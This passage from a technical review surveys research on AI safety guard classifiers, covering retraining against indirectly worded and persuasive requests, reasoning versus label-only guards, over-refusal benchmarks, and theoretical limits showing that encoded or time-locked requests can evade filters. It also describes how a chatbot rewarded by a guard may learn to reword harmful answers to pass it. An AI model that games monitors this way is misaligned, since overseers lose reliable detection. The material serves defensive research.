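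The next table shows the effect of the OR-Bench prompts. It also reports the guard's recall on 24 sets of harmful requests that it had not trained on. In five of those sets, the requests come with persuasive arguments.

| Version of Qwen3Guard | Indirect requests caught | XSTest flagged | All 24 unseen sets | Persuasion sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 24% | 0.4% | 44% | 8% |
| Harmful and harmless in three wordings | 89% | 9.4% | 55% | 36% |
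| The same, plus OR-Bench | 91% | 8.3% | 44% | 4% |
| Harmful in original wording, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 9.6% | 33% | 0% |
| Final version | 88% | 4.8% | 52% | 23% |

Training on OR-Bench barely reduced the guard's false alarms on XSTest, and it erased the entire gain on the unseen sets. OR-Bench's prompts are indirect, close to harmful subjects, and labelled "safe", so the guard learned to treat that style as safe whether or not the request was harmful. People who use persuasion to get harmful help write in much the same way.

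Retraining did the most damage when the harmful training requests kept their original wording. Nearly all of those requests were direct or blunt, so the training data had almost no harmful indirect requests to keep the guard from learning that indirect requests are safe. The guard then caught fewer indirect requests than it had before any retraining.

When the training data also contained harmful requests in three wordings, recall on Karne's own test requests stayed at 91%, so the harm from OR-Bench was visible only on the unseen sets. The guard had apparently learned to handle requests reworded in Karne's way, but not indirect wording in general.

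### What the final version gave up

For the final version, Karne wrote 450 matched negatives, which are harmless requests that contain alarming words, each in the same three wordings. Alarming words then appeared under the "safe" label at every level of explicitness.

Matched harmless requests could not replace ordinary ones in training. When Karne replaced the ordinary requests with matched ones, the guard scored 7% to 11% of ordinary WildChat prompts close to 1, the maximum. To keep false alarms at 1%, the threshold had to rise to 0.9995, and recall on indirect requests fell to 40%. With both kinds of harmless request, recall stayed at 90% and the guard flagged 6.8% of XSTest. More than tripling the number of matched requests made almost no further difference.

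The final version also used distillation, which here means training the new guard to stay close to the old one's judgments. For each harmless example, the quantity that training tries to minimize is

$$-\log s_{\text{safe}} + w \sum_k s_k \log \frac{s_k}{t_k}$$

where $s_k$ is the retrained guard's probability for label $k$ (safe, controversial or unsafe), $t_k$ is the original guard's probability for the same label, and $w$ sets the strength of the second term. That term is zero when the two guards agree and grows as they diverge. It applies only to harmless examples, so the guard remains free to change its mind about harmful ones.

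With distillation, false alarms on XSTest fell to 4.8%, about half the rate before Karne added matched negatives, but recall on the persuasion sets also fell, from 36% to 23%. Recall on three other sets, made up largely of jailbreak attempts and toxic chat, rose from 69% to 74%. Karne leaves the tradeoff to each operator. A service with many programmers or nurses among its users might accept weaker detection of persuasion to reduce false alarms.

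An operator could instead keep the original guard and lower its threshold. In Karne's results, the original Qwen3Guard, set to flag 2% of ordinary prompts, caught 53% of the requests in the unseen sets and flagged 1.6% of XSTest. The final retrained version, set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, caught 52% and flagged 4.8% of XSTest. On unfamiliar requests, retraining therefore improved detection about as much as doubling the allowed rate of false alarms on ordinary prompts, and that improvement is still worth having on a large service.

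The retrained guard did much better than the original guard on Karne's own indirect requests. The original caught only 68% of them, even when it was flagging 10% of ordinary prompts. But the same process produced both those test requests and the training data. The 24 unseen sets are a harder test of whether the guard learned something general, although 21 are variants of a single benchmark.

### Making a guard agree with itself

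Karne needed a label for every request. Pinneri and Louizos found that ordinary paraphrases often flip a guard's classification of an answer, and then developed a training method that needs no labels. It only trains the guard to give all paraphrases of an answer about the same score.

The guard scores $n$ paraphrases, giving each a probability $p_i$ of being safe. The method sets one target $\hat p$ for the whole group, and training then reduces the average distance from it:

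$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat p|$$

The results depend heavily on the target score used in training. Suppose a guard gives five paraphrases of a harmful answer safety scores of 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.40 and 0.90. Training towards their mean, 0.33, would make the guard *more* confident that the three lowest-scoring paraphrases are safe. Training towards the median, 0.14, would avoid most of this problem.

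Pinneri and Louizos wanted an even more cautious target. They convert the scores to log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, and use the quartiles to check whether the scores have a long tail on one side. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which is 0.12 in this example. If a few score much less safe, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th percentile, slightly to the unsafe side of the median.

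Training towards the mean often gave the lowest flip rates, but partly for a bad reason. It pushed scores upwards until some guards no longer rated any answer as confidently unsafe. A guard that calls everything safe is perfectly consistent. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a public set of answers with human safety labels, fell slightly with the mean and with the median. With the cautious target it rose for five of the six guards:

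| Guard | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

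The flip rates give equal weight to three groups of answers, those the guard had rated confidently safe, uncertain and confidently unsafe. They overstate how often verdicts flip in practice, because most answers are confidently safe and those rarely flipped even before training. The paper's headline accuracy gain of about 2.5% is relative, and the average gain in the table is about 1.6 percentage points.

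Training a guard to judge paraphrases consistently doesn't make its verdicts correct. After training, ShieldGemma 2B was the most consistent of the six guards but was still wrong about half the time. The training can also spread a mistake from one wording to another. Llama Guard 3 8B originally gave "Don't let anyone in" a safety score of 0.21 and the paraphrase "Prevent any unauthorized access" a score of 0.90. After training, the paraphrase scored 0.44, low enough for the guard to classify it as unsafe, though it looks harmless by itself.

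In odd styles that the guards had not trained on, such as legalese and pirate talk, all six flipped less often from confidently unsafe to safe, but three flipped more often from confidently safe to unsafe. For Granite Guardian 8B, the share of confidently safe answers with at least one flip rose from 19% to 27%.

The method also trains a guard to ignore only the kinds of variation in its training paraphrases. Those paraphrases kept the original tone, so the training included little of the deliberate softening that caused so many misses in Karne's test. The same procedure could be applied to softened versions, but if the guard rated most of them as safe, the training target could be wrong for the whole group.

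### Writing both sides of every boundary

HaloGuard's developers designed their training set so that no writing style would appear under only one label. They started with written policies divided into 2,940 narrow topics and had language models write about 1.26 million examples. For each harmful topic, they created a harmless counterpart that keeps the subject and much of the vocabulary but changes the purpose. As an invented example, a request for help setting off the office fire alarm to get out of a meeting could be paired with a question about how offices discourage people from doing that.

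Disguises such as role-play framings, unusual formatting and encodings also appear on both harmful and harmless training examples, so the classifier should not treat them as evidence of harm.

*HaloGuard 1.0* also separates two kinds of false alarm. A guard may flag a harmless request because it is close to a forbidden subject, or flag an everyday request because of an irrelevant feature such as an aggressive tone. To address the first kind, about 48% of the examples are harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones. To address the second, 17% are ordinary harmless requests. The remaining 35% are harmful. Karne's failed attempt to train without ordinary requests supports including both kinds of harmless request.

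The smaller of the two HaloGuard models, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 score of 90.9 over seven public sets of requests. The best other open guard in the comparison averaged 87.0 and is about nine times as large. The smaller HaloGuard model missed 9.5% of harmful requests and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones.

This is a strong result for such a small model, but it doesn't show how much the paired examples contributed, because the guards being compared differ in many other ways. HaloGuard's developers also drew on the training portions of four of the seven test collections for phrasing and hard negatives. HaloGuard's largest leads were on two of those four, ToxicChat and WildGuardTest, so familiarity with their style may have helped. The training data also included nearly 10,000 harmless examples based on XSTest, which makes XSTest a poor test of this guard.

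HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of its failures and concluded that most of its apparent misses were labelling mistakes in the benchmarks. But they judged the cases by their own policy, so some of the supposed mistakes may be differences between that policy and the benchmarks' policies.

### When the guard doesn't know the word

Balanced wording can't help a guard that lacks the knowledge to recognize a hazard. In finance, a "haircut" is a reduction in the value assigned to an asset, usually to allow for risk. A guard that recognized only the hairdressing sense could miss a request for help with financial deception.

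In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model on technical vocabulary. They collected 2,646 terms from Wikipedia articles on finance, medicine and law, and had GPT-4o write harmful requests using them. Three other language models labelled the examples, and the researchers kept an example only if at least two of the models chose the same category of harm. The training set combined about 20,000 of these specialist examples with about 37,000 general ones.

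The specialist test set contains little wording that lexical moderation could flag. Perspective API and OpenAI's older moderation tool both had F1 scores below 1 out of 100 on it. The table gives the scores of two earlier guard models and of ExpGuard with and without its specialist training data.

| Guard | Specialist requests | Specialist answers |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| Aegis-Guard (defensive) | 82.9 | 87.2 |
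| ExpGuard without specialist data | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 |

The specialist data accounts for nearly all of ExpGuard's lead on requests. It added only 0.7 points on answers, so the general training data must explain most of the improvement there. Specialist training did not noticeably weaken ExpGuard on public benchmarks, where it averaged 85.7 for requests and 78.5 for answers, close to WildGuard's 84.2 and 78.8.

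GPT-4o invented the harmful requests about each term, while a separate process turned Wikipedia articles into the harmless ones. If the two processes left different traces in the phrasing, a guard could have relied on those traces and still scored well on the test set, because its requests came from the same two processes. A fairer test would use requests written by people who work in these fields. Several of the researchers have banking experience and checked the finance labels, but the medical and legal labels had no such check.

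Choi and colleagues also saw signs of shortcut learning in older guards. Some of them detected *more* of the harmful specialist requests after an automatic tool had disguised the requests to get past safety measures. The researchers suspect that these guards missed the harm in the plain requests and reacted to the strange form of the disguised ones.

### Penalizing the model's wording instead

All these methods change the classifier, not the text it judges. A developer could also take a very different approach and train the model that produces the text, penalizing it whenever its wording sets off a monitor.

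Karne's retraining gave the guard more ways to recognize a hazard without making the requests less informative. A penalty on the model's wording, by contrast, could remove information that the guard needs. If a developer uses a guard's score as a reward when training a chatbot, the chatbot may learn to avoid harmful answers or to word them so that the guard scores them as safe. Such rewording is easier when the guard depends heavily on wording, because a change of tone is then enough to get a safe score.

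## Whether detection needs reasoning about consequences

Karne's retrained guard learned to catch indirect requests from labelled examples alone, without writing out what would happen if the model answered. Wu and colleagues think that labels encourage a model to rely on surface features, and that safety training should teach it to think through consequences instead. Other researchers have removed the written reasoning from guard models and found that the guards did just as well.

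### How CB-Bench measures attention to consequences

Wu and colleagues call a model's failure to take outcomes into account "consequence-blindness". To measure it, they built CB-Bench, a set of 600 requests in 150 groups of four. Each group has one request for each combination of risky or safe wording with a risky or safe outcome. GPT-4o drafted the requests, and the researchers filtered them by hand.

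Every request consists of a background sentence, which determines how risky the wording is, and a question, which determines how risky the outcome is. Suppose a chatbot must not help anyone spoil a surprise party. The risky question could be "How might somebody find out about a party in advance?" and the safe one could be "Is it rude to spoil a surprise?" Either question could follow "I want to ruin my friend's party" or "I'm planning my friend's party".

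The benchmark produces two rates. The first, $J$, covers the groups in which a model refused the risky question after a hostile background, and counts how often it answered the same question after a friendly one. The second, $R$, covers the groups in which it answered the safe question after a friendly background, and counts how often it refused after a hostile one. The CB-Score combines them:

$$\text{CB-Score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(J \times \text{harmfulness} + R \times \text{helpfulness})$$

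GPT-4o rates how harmful the risky answers are and how much help the user loses because of the refusals. The result is rescaled to between 0 and 1, where lower is better.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 open models, all now old. The table shows three standard models, each followed by a closely related reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before answering.

| Model | Risky questions answered ($J$) | Safe questions refused ($R$) | CB-Score |
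|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.0% | 42.7% | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B (reasoning) | 83.8% | 8.7% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.1% | 26.7% | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 14B (reasoning) | 67.6% | 9.3% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3 30B | 20.3% | 38.2% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking (reasoning) | 18.1% | 57.5% | 0.32 |

Models that gave fewer harmful answers generally refused more harmless questions. The CB-Score doesn't show which of these faults a model has, since the first DeepSeek model and Qwen3 Thinking have similar scores but opposite faults.

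The reasoning model scored worse in all three pairs. Wu and colleagues attribute this mainly to needless refusals, but that explanation fits only the Qwen3 pair. The DeepSeek models refused very little and answered more of the risky questions. They may have lost some of their safety training when DeepSeek retrained them to reason. If so, the result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning itself.

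The first rate also leaves out every group in which a model answered the openly hostile request, so it doesn't penalize a model for those answers. The 83.8% for the first DeepSeek model would fit 31 groups out of 37, meaning it would have answered the hostile version in the other 113. When three people rated the harmfulness of a sample of answers on a five-point scale, their ratings were within a point of each other only 61% of the time.

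A bigger limitation is that CB-Bench contains few hazards like the advice about burning oil. Its risky questions are neutral in tone but ask directly for dangerous information. A model can recognize the risk without working out a hidden consequence, as long as the reassuring sentence before the question doesn't mislead it. An output classifier that read only the answer would not see that sentence.

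### Training models to write about outcomes

Wu and colleagues also built a training set, CS-Chain-4k, with 4,000 requests and answers. Some requests are harmful, many of them disguised, and others are harmless but contain alarming words. A Qwen3 reasoning model wrote the answers after generating reasoning about the consequences, and an automatic filter removed requests for which it produced no safe answer.

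For comparison, they made a second set using the same requests but general safety reasoning, and a third by deleting the reasoning from the second. They trained two chat models on each set. The persuasive requests in the table come from the StrongREJECT benchmark, and the harmless questions with alarming words come from XSTest.

| Model and training | Persuasive harmful requests answered | XSTest questions answered | Safe CB-Bench questions refused |
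|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 72.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| No written reasoning | 37.3% | 68.7% | 68.8% |
| General safety reasoning | 42.2% | 68.4% | 55.0% |
| Reasoning about outcomes | 35.3% | 70.6% | 53.2% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 92.8% | 70.7% | 17.3% |
| No written reasoning | 31.2% | 41.9% | 74.2% |
| General safety reasoning | 25.7% | 62.4% | 52.9% |
| Reasoning about outcomes | 23.0% | 67.9% | 51.3% |

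The models got most of their protection against persuasion without any written reasoning. On Qwen, the difference between 37.3% and 35.3% is well within the margin of error. Reasoning helped Mistral more, mainly by preventing needless refusals. The trained model answered 67.9% of the XSTest questions when it reasoned about outcomes, but only 41.9% without reasoning.

Comparing the general and deleted versions gives the cleanest test of written reasoning, because the deleted version is the general one with its reasoning removed. On Qwen, deleting the reasoning left XSTest results almost unchanged and, if anything, improved resistance to persuasion. On Mistral, it made both results worse. Reasoning about outcomes beat general reasoning on every measure in the table, although some of the differences are small enough to be chance.

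All three kinds of training at least doubled how often the models refused safe CB-Bench questions. Qwen's refusals on XSTest didn't show this increase, perhaps because the training set included harmless requests much like XSTest's, such as ones about ending a computer process. The safe questions in CB-Bench follow a hostile background, and the trained models apparently still reacted to it.

Before any training, Wu and colleagues tried instructing the models to consider consequences. Qwen then answered 27.0% of the persuasive harmful requests, compared with 35.0% under a general safety instruction and 72.8% with neither instruction. But it also answered only 50.0% of the XSTest questions, down from 65.6%.

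The researchers also trained a probe to detect outcome risk from Qwen's activations, using requests whose wording and outcome risks agreed, and tested it on requests where the two conflicted. The probe was almost always right in the middle layers, so they concluded that the model recognizes the risk but doesn't consistently act on it. However, every question in the conflicting requests also appears word for word in a request where the risks agreed. Unless the researchers kept requests that share a question from being split between training and testing, the probe may have recognized the questions rather than the risk.

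All of these results concern chat models, which have to produce an acceptable answer. A guard only has to label the text, which may require less reasoning.

### Taking the reasoning out of a guard

GuardReasoner is a guard model that writes out its reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before it gives a verdict. Its public training set contains 127,465 examples with labels and reasoning. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compares two versions of the same small Llama model trained on this set, one on the reasoning and the labels and the other on the labels alone, with everything else kept the same.

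Over three training runs, the version with reasoning had an average F1 score of 81.35, and the version without it averaged 81.42. On T5, a different small model, reasoning reduced the score from 80.02 to 72.97. Na also trained LeanGuard, a label-only guard with 395 million parameters, which scored 82.90. The released GuardReasoner models with 1 and 3 billion parameters scored 82.05 and 82.50. LeanGuard's score shows that a small guard can do well without reasoning, but because LeanGuard uses a newer kind of base model, the higher score can't be attributed to removing the reasoning.

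The paper's conclusion extends the controlled result to models with 3 billion parameters. The evidence for this is weaker, because Na compared GuardReasoner at that size only with the much smaller LeanGuard.

Na next asked whether the written reasoning affects GuardReasoner's verdict. Generating new reasoning for the same text changed the verdict only 5.08% of the time. This doesn't prove the reasoning is useless, because GuardReasoner might need it and still reach the same verdict each time. Similarly, someone who needs paper to multiply 17 by 24 should get the same answer on every attempt.

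Na got better evidence from a probe trained on the guard's activations at the moment of the verdict and applied to earlier points in the reasoning. The probe's average confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start and at the end. The guard seems to have reached its verdict early and then written a justification.

Na suggests these results could mean either that guards don't need written reasoning or that current benchmarks are too easy for it to help. A single direction in LeanGuard's activations separated harmful from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.926, so most of the test items probably required little reasoning, which supports the second explanation. Na expects reasoning to help more when a policy has several steps, when rules interact, or when a guard has to look something up.

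Hazards in harmless words may be another such case. None of the controlled comparisons in the paper isolates them.

### What reasoning does to the threshold

Written reasoning can also make a detector miss more cases when false alarms must be kept rare. In *Reasoning's Razor*, researchers at Apple tested this on safety classification and on detecting false statements in AI answers. A guard based on Llama 3 8B was more accurate overall when it reasoned, but with the false positive rate held to 1%, its recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without.

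Reasoning can make a guard catch fewer hazards when few false alarms are allowed, because it pushes scores towards 0 or 1. Suppose a guard gives a score of nearly 1 to 80% of hazards and to 3% of harmless texts. An operator who can tolerate only 1% false alarms has to set the threshold among those scores, which barely distinguish hazards from harmless texts. A guard that makes more mistakes overall but gives doubtful texts middling scores may catch more hazards at that false-alarm rate.

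The Apple researchers tracked the probability of "unsafe" as the reasoning progressed. It rose from 9% to 99% in one harmless example, and it rose steadily on average across the false alarms. Na found that confidence hardly changed on average, but across a different set of cases, so the two findings need not conflict. The Apple researchers selected texts that ended up with a high score, which accounts for some of the upward trend. Their result shows that reasoning can lead a guard to make a mistake, but it doesn't measure how often reasoning corrects one.

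Na found a similar gap at a 1% false positive rate, where LeanGuard's recall was 44.8% and GuardReasoner's was 10.1%. These are different models, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

A reasoning guard with poor recall at a strict threshold may still have understood the text. Changing how the guard produces its score can recover some of the lost recall. In *Reasoning's Razor*, telling the reasoning model QwQ-32B to flag a text only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1%.

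Averaging the scores with and without reasoning also helped in detecting false statements, a task where a model compares an answer with reference material. On questions about Covid, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% with the average. Reasoning helped a lot here even at a strict threshold, perhaps because checking an answer against a document takes more working out than spotting an openly harmful request.

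### Fast guards for answers

An output classifier has to check text as fast as the model writes it, so the delay from long reasoning is a particular problem. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) presents ResponseGuard, a 2-billion-parameter guard for text and images that outputs only a label, without reasoning. On answers, it scored 77.31, and a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard scored 76.56. On requests, the reasoning guard scored higher, 78.71 to 75.91, mostly because of its results on images. The two guards have different base models, so this isn't a controlled test of reasoning.

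ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds per verdict, and the reasoning guard took about 10 seconds. Checking a million exchanges one at a time on the same hardware would take ResponseGuard about 19 hours and the reasoning guard about 117 days.

ResponseGuard is fast enough to check an answer after every sentence. At one setting it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones, which would be far too many for an ordinary chatbot.

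Na argues that detecting harmful answers rarely requires reasoning about consequences because the evidence of harm is usually in the answer itself. This is reasonable for a list of instructions for something openly dangerous, but much less convincing for advice to put water on burning oil, where the answer omits the fact that makes the advice dangerous.

Na suggests running a fast guard on everything and sending uncertain cases to a reasoning model or a person. The reasoning model would then check only what the fast guard passed on, as in OpenAI's biology monitor, so it would miss any harmlessly worded hazard that the guard confidently labelled safe.

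### Two guards that benefited from reasoning

A guard could also reason without writing anything down. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, trained a guard called CoLaGuard to do this. They started with a model that wrote its reasoning in words, then replaced the written steps one by one with hidden steps. In a hidden step, the model feeds its own activations back in as the next input:

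$$\tilde e_t = \alpha\, h_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\, e_{\text{pred}}$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the model's activations at the previous position, and $e_{\text{pred}}$ is a weighted average of the representations of the words it was most likely to generate next. During training, $\alpha$ fell from 1 to 0.6. Including the likely words keeps the input closer to what the model normally receives.

CoLaGuard had an F1 score of 83.78, almost the same as GuardReasoner's 83.77, and was 12.9 times as fast. It also scored 8.24 points higher than Llama Guard 3, but that model was trained on different data, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to reasoning.

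The more relevant result is that the same trained guard scored higher with more hidden steps: 80.92 with none, 82.31 with two, 82.43 with four and 83.78 with six. The steps evidently helped that guard, but Sai and colleagues had trained it to use six, so removing them put it in an unfamiliar situation. A label-only guard, trained from the start to give an immediate verdict, might score above 80.92, but they report none trained on the same data.

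Lin, You and colleagues (2026) did include that control in *Reflect-Guard*. They retrained Llama Guard 3 on 1,000 examples to write a short analysis of a request before its verdict. GPT-4o-mini wrote the analyses for training. They tested on WildGuardTest, a public collection of requests in which some of the harmful ones are disguised, for instance as fiction or role-play. The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the paper's reported precision and recall.

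| Version of Llama Guard 3 | Recall on disguised requests | F1 on all requests | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 51.3% | 77.0 | about 5% |
| Told to write an analysis, no training | 48.7% | 76.1 | about 5% |
| Trained on labels only | 84.5% | 86.0 | about 10% |
| Trained on analyses written without the label | 84.8% | 83.6 | about 12% |
| Trained on analyses written with the label | 92.1% | 84.2 | about 15% |

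Labels alone produced most of the improvement. Adding analyses raised recall on disguised requests only when GPT-4o-mini had access to the correct label while writing the analyses, and false alarms rose too. On the disguised part of the test, the share of flags that were correct fell from 78.9% with labels alone to 71.0% with analyses added. Without a comparison at the same false positive rate, it's unclear whether the analyses made the guard better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

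Lin and colleagues argue that this was more than a general increase in suspicion, because the guard flagged undisguised requests slightly less readily than before. It may still have learned to treat disguise as a sign of harm. Many of its new false alarms were harmless requests that involved role-play or touched on sensitive subjects. More than three quarters of its training examples were harmful, so they included relatively few innocent uses of the same styles.

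Three versions of the guard (as released, trained on labels, and trained on analyses written with the label) missed the same 78 harmful requests. Many of these concerned private information or social stereotypes, and some were short, ordinary questions with no disguise. Lin and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few examples of these harms. If so, the guard needed to learn what counts as harmful before an analysis could help it.

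### Knowing the facts, inferring the outcome and writing it down

People debating whether detection needs reasoning mix up three abilities: knowing a relevant fact, inferring harm from it, and writing that inference down. To recognize the danger in the advice about burning oil, a guard has to know how water affects burning oil and infer from that fact that the advice could get somebody hurt. It may or may not write the inference down.

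Reasoning can't supply a fact that the guard neither has nor can infer, such as the financial meaning of "haircut" or the friends' agreement about "the dentist appointment". Better training data, a search tool or more of the conversation would help in these cases.

A guard can also fail to use facts it has. This often happened in the earlier test with pictures and questions until the models had a written safety policy. Wu and colleagues have this kind of failure in mind. The improvement with a policy is better evidence for it than CB-Bench, where the question already makes the danger plain.

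Na's controlled comparison tests only the effect of writing out reasoning. A guard trained on labels may still infer consequences internally, so the finding that written reasoning adds nothing on standard benchmarks is compatible with Wu and colleagues' claim that a good detector has to take outcomes into account. CoLaGuard gained from extra computation that produced no text, which is another reason to distinguish inferring consequences from writing them out.

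A guard model can give a correct verdict without inferring anything. For example, it may flag advice to put water on burning oil because the warning against doing so appeared many times in its training data. To test inference, researchers would need combinations that are unlikely to be in that data.

### An experiment that could settle it

A decisive test would start with one base model and one set of labelled examples, as Na's did, but use hazards worded harmlessly. Each hazard would need a safe counterpart in nearly the same words, so that neither vocabulary nor tone reveals which is hazardous. For example, advice to put water on burning oil could be paired with advice to put water on burning paper.

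The researchers would train one version of the guard on labels alone and another to write out the consequences before giving a label. Because extra tokens give a model more computation regardless of their content, they would also need a third version that writes equally long text on something else, such as a summary of the request. A fourth version could use hidden steps.

They would then test each version with and without the relevant fact in its input. The fact should accompany both members of a pair, because a warning about burning oil that appeared only beside the dangerous advice would reveal the label. The pattern of results would show what the guard had been lacking:

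| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The fact alone is enough for the label-only guard | It lacked knowledge |
| The fact helps only guards with hidden steps or written reasoning | It needed more computation to infer the outcome |
| Only writing about consequences helps, and other text of the same length doesn't | It needed to write the inference down |
| The label-only guard does as well as the others throughout | Extra reasoning is unnecessary for these hazards |

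All versions would need the same false positive rate, preferably 1% or lower, measured on both ordinary traffic and the safe counterparts. Otherwise a version could seem better just because it flags more, as may have happened with Reflect-Guard. The test would also need several training runs and model sizes, since the same training had such different effects on Qwen and Mistral.

It isn't clear that anyone has run this exact experiment. Lin and colleagues come closest. They used the same base model for each version and tested disguised requests, but they trained each version only once and didn't match the false positive rates. Na used a better control but easier test items. In Karne's test, the reasoning guard gpt-oss-safeguard depended less on wording than the other guards did, but its base model is also different and much larger.

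Some of the necessary data already exists. Karne's 647 requests in three wordings, with matched harmless requests, could be used to test whether reasoning helps a guard recognize an unstated aim. Recognizing an aim is different from predicting the effect of bad advice. SafeText pairs dangerous advice with safe advice for the same situation, but it has only 370 dangerous items, so a recall of 75% would be uncertain by more than four percentage points either way. SafeText has also been public since 2022, so newer models may have been trained on it.

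The closest match may be TriggerBench, a dataset of 5,600 picture-text pairs from *ThinkingGuard* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Half of the pairs are unsafe, and only because of how the picture and text combine. Each unsafe pair has a safe counterpart with the same text and main object but different surroundings. In the earlier bookcase example, the safe counterpart would keep the question about decorating the top shelf but show a bookcase with nothing about to fall.

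Zhang and colleagues used part of this set to train a guard that works through the user's aim, the objects and their relationships before it gives a verdict. They report that it outperformed leading commercial models. Those models presumably weren't trained on similar pairs, so some or all of the guard's advantage may come from having seen similar examples rather than from reasoning.

A text version of the experiment shouldn't need much computing, since Lin and colleagues trained their guard in about an hour on a single graphics processor. Writing enough examples of unfamiliar hazards, each with a convincing safe counterpart, would probably take much longer.

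## Theoretical limits on filtering by meaning

Retraining and extra reasoning can reduce a guard's misses, but so far neither has eliminated them. Two groups of researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter (a safety classifier that blocks whatever it flags) could catch everything. The assumptions matter because some of them are very different from the case of a user who simply words a dangerous request politely.

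### Questions that no program can always answer

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) builds on a classic result that some yes-or-no questions about computer programs are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer them correctly in every case, however long it runs.

Suppose a perfect checker could read any program and predict whether it will ever print the word "cake". A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, prints "cake" if the checker predicts it won't, and stops without printing anything if the checker predicts it will. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so a perfect checker can't exist.

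Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly answer a question about what a program computes for every program, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Language models write programs, including malicious ones, so Glukhov and colleagues conclude that no filter can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour is acceptable.

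The theorem assumes unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real computers. In principle, a checker could follow a real program through every state it can reach. But a program with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, so this would still be difficult in practice.

More importantly, the theorem covers only programs, so it doesn't apply to advice such as putting water on burning oil. Even for programs, it rules out only a filter that catches every malicious program and never blocks a harmless one. A filter that blocked every program it couldn't verify would catch all the malicious ones, but it would also block a lot of harmless software.

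### When any answer could be in code

The second argument in *LLM Censorship* works for texts of limited length, and it resembles the problem of the friends who call their surprise party "the dentist appointment". It depends on three assumptions:

1. If a text is forbidden, any reversible rewriting of it is also forbidden when the reader knows how to reverse it.
2. The model can carry out any reversible rewriting that a user describes.
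3. The filter sees only the answer and doesn't know which rewritings the user can reverse.

Any permitted text could then be a forbidden one in code. If $\Sigma^n$ is the set of all texts up to length $n$, and $P$ is the set that the filter permits, only two possibilities are left:

$$P = \varnothing \quad \text{or} \quad P = \Sigma^n$$

The filter has to block everything or nothing.

This conclusion is so extreme because the proof assumes that a filter must block any message that could be in code. Real classifiers work with probabilities, so they can pass a message that is very unlikely to be in code. Glukhov and colleagues also point out that models don't always follow complicated instructions correctly, and that attackers often don't know which texts a filter permits. Models have probably become better at following such instructions since 2023, partly because they have gained tools for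 running programs.

The argument doesn't cover an exchange classifier, which can see a code that the user set up in the request. It also doesn't cover probes, because Glukhov and colleagues left out methods that read a model's internal activations. They expected that exchange classifiers would still face undecidable questions about programs, and that it could be hard to guarantee that a method based on activations was reliable.

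Glukhov and colleagues also show that a model with only two permitted answers could, in principle, convey any information one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 answers, and an operator who watches for unusual use has a good chance of noticing that. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by controlling access and monitoring users, instead of waiting for a classifier good enough to solve it.

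### A filter with less time than the model

A code normally requires the model and the user to share a secret. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved a limit on filtering that holds even without a shared secret. An earlier version of the paper was titled *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025).

The proof uses two ideas from cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but takes a long series of steps to solve, and extra computers don't help because each step needs the result of the one before. Cryptographers proposed these puzzles in 1996 as a way to send a message that nobody can read until later.

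The theorem concerns a filter that reads only requests. It assumes that innocent users have a great many possible requests to choose from, and that the filter has to let nearly all of these through. Then, if time-lock puzzles and one-way functions exist, there is a model and a way of writing harmful requests such that:

- the requests get harmful answers from the model, and
- no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell them from innocent requests.

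An innocent request can be worded in many ways, and the choice among them is partly random. The proof replaces this randomness with a puzzle whose solution reveals the harmful request. The puzzle looks random to anyone who hasn't solved it, so the wording looks like an ordinary user's. Solving it takes more time than the filter has, but the model has enough.

*Lecture 18* (Marinov and Fitzgerald, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Greg Gluch, one of Ball's co-authors, defines "much faster" precisely. If the model takes about $t$ steps per token, the theorem covers filters that take far fewer than $t^{\varepsilon}$ steps, where $\varepsilon$ is some constant between 0 and 1. If $\varepsilon$ were one half and the model took a trillion steps, the theorem would cover only filters that take far fewer than a million.

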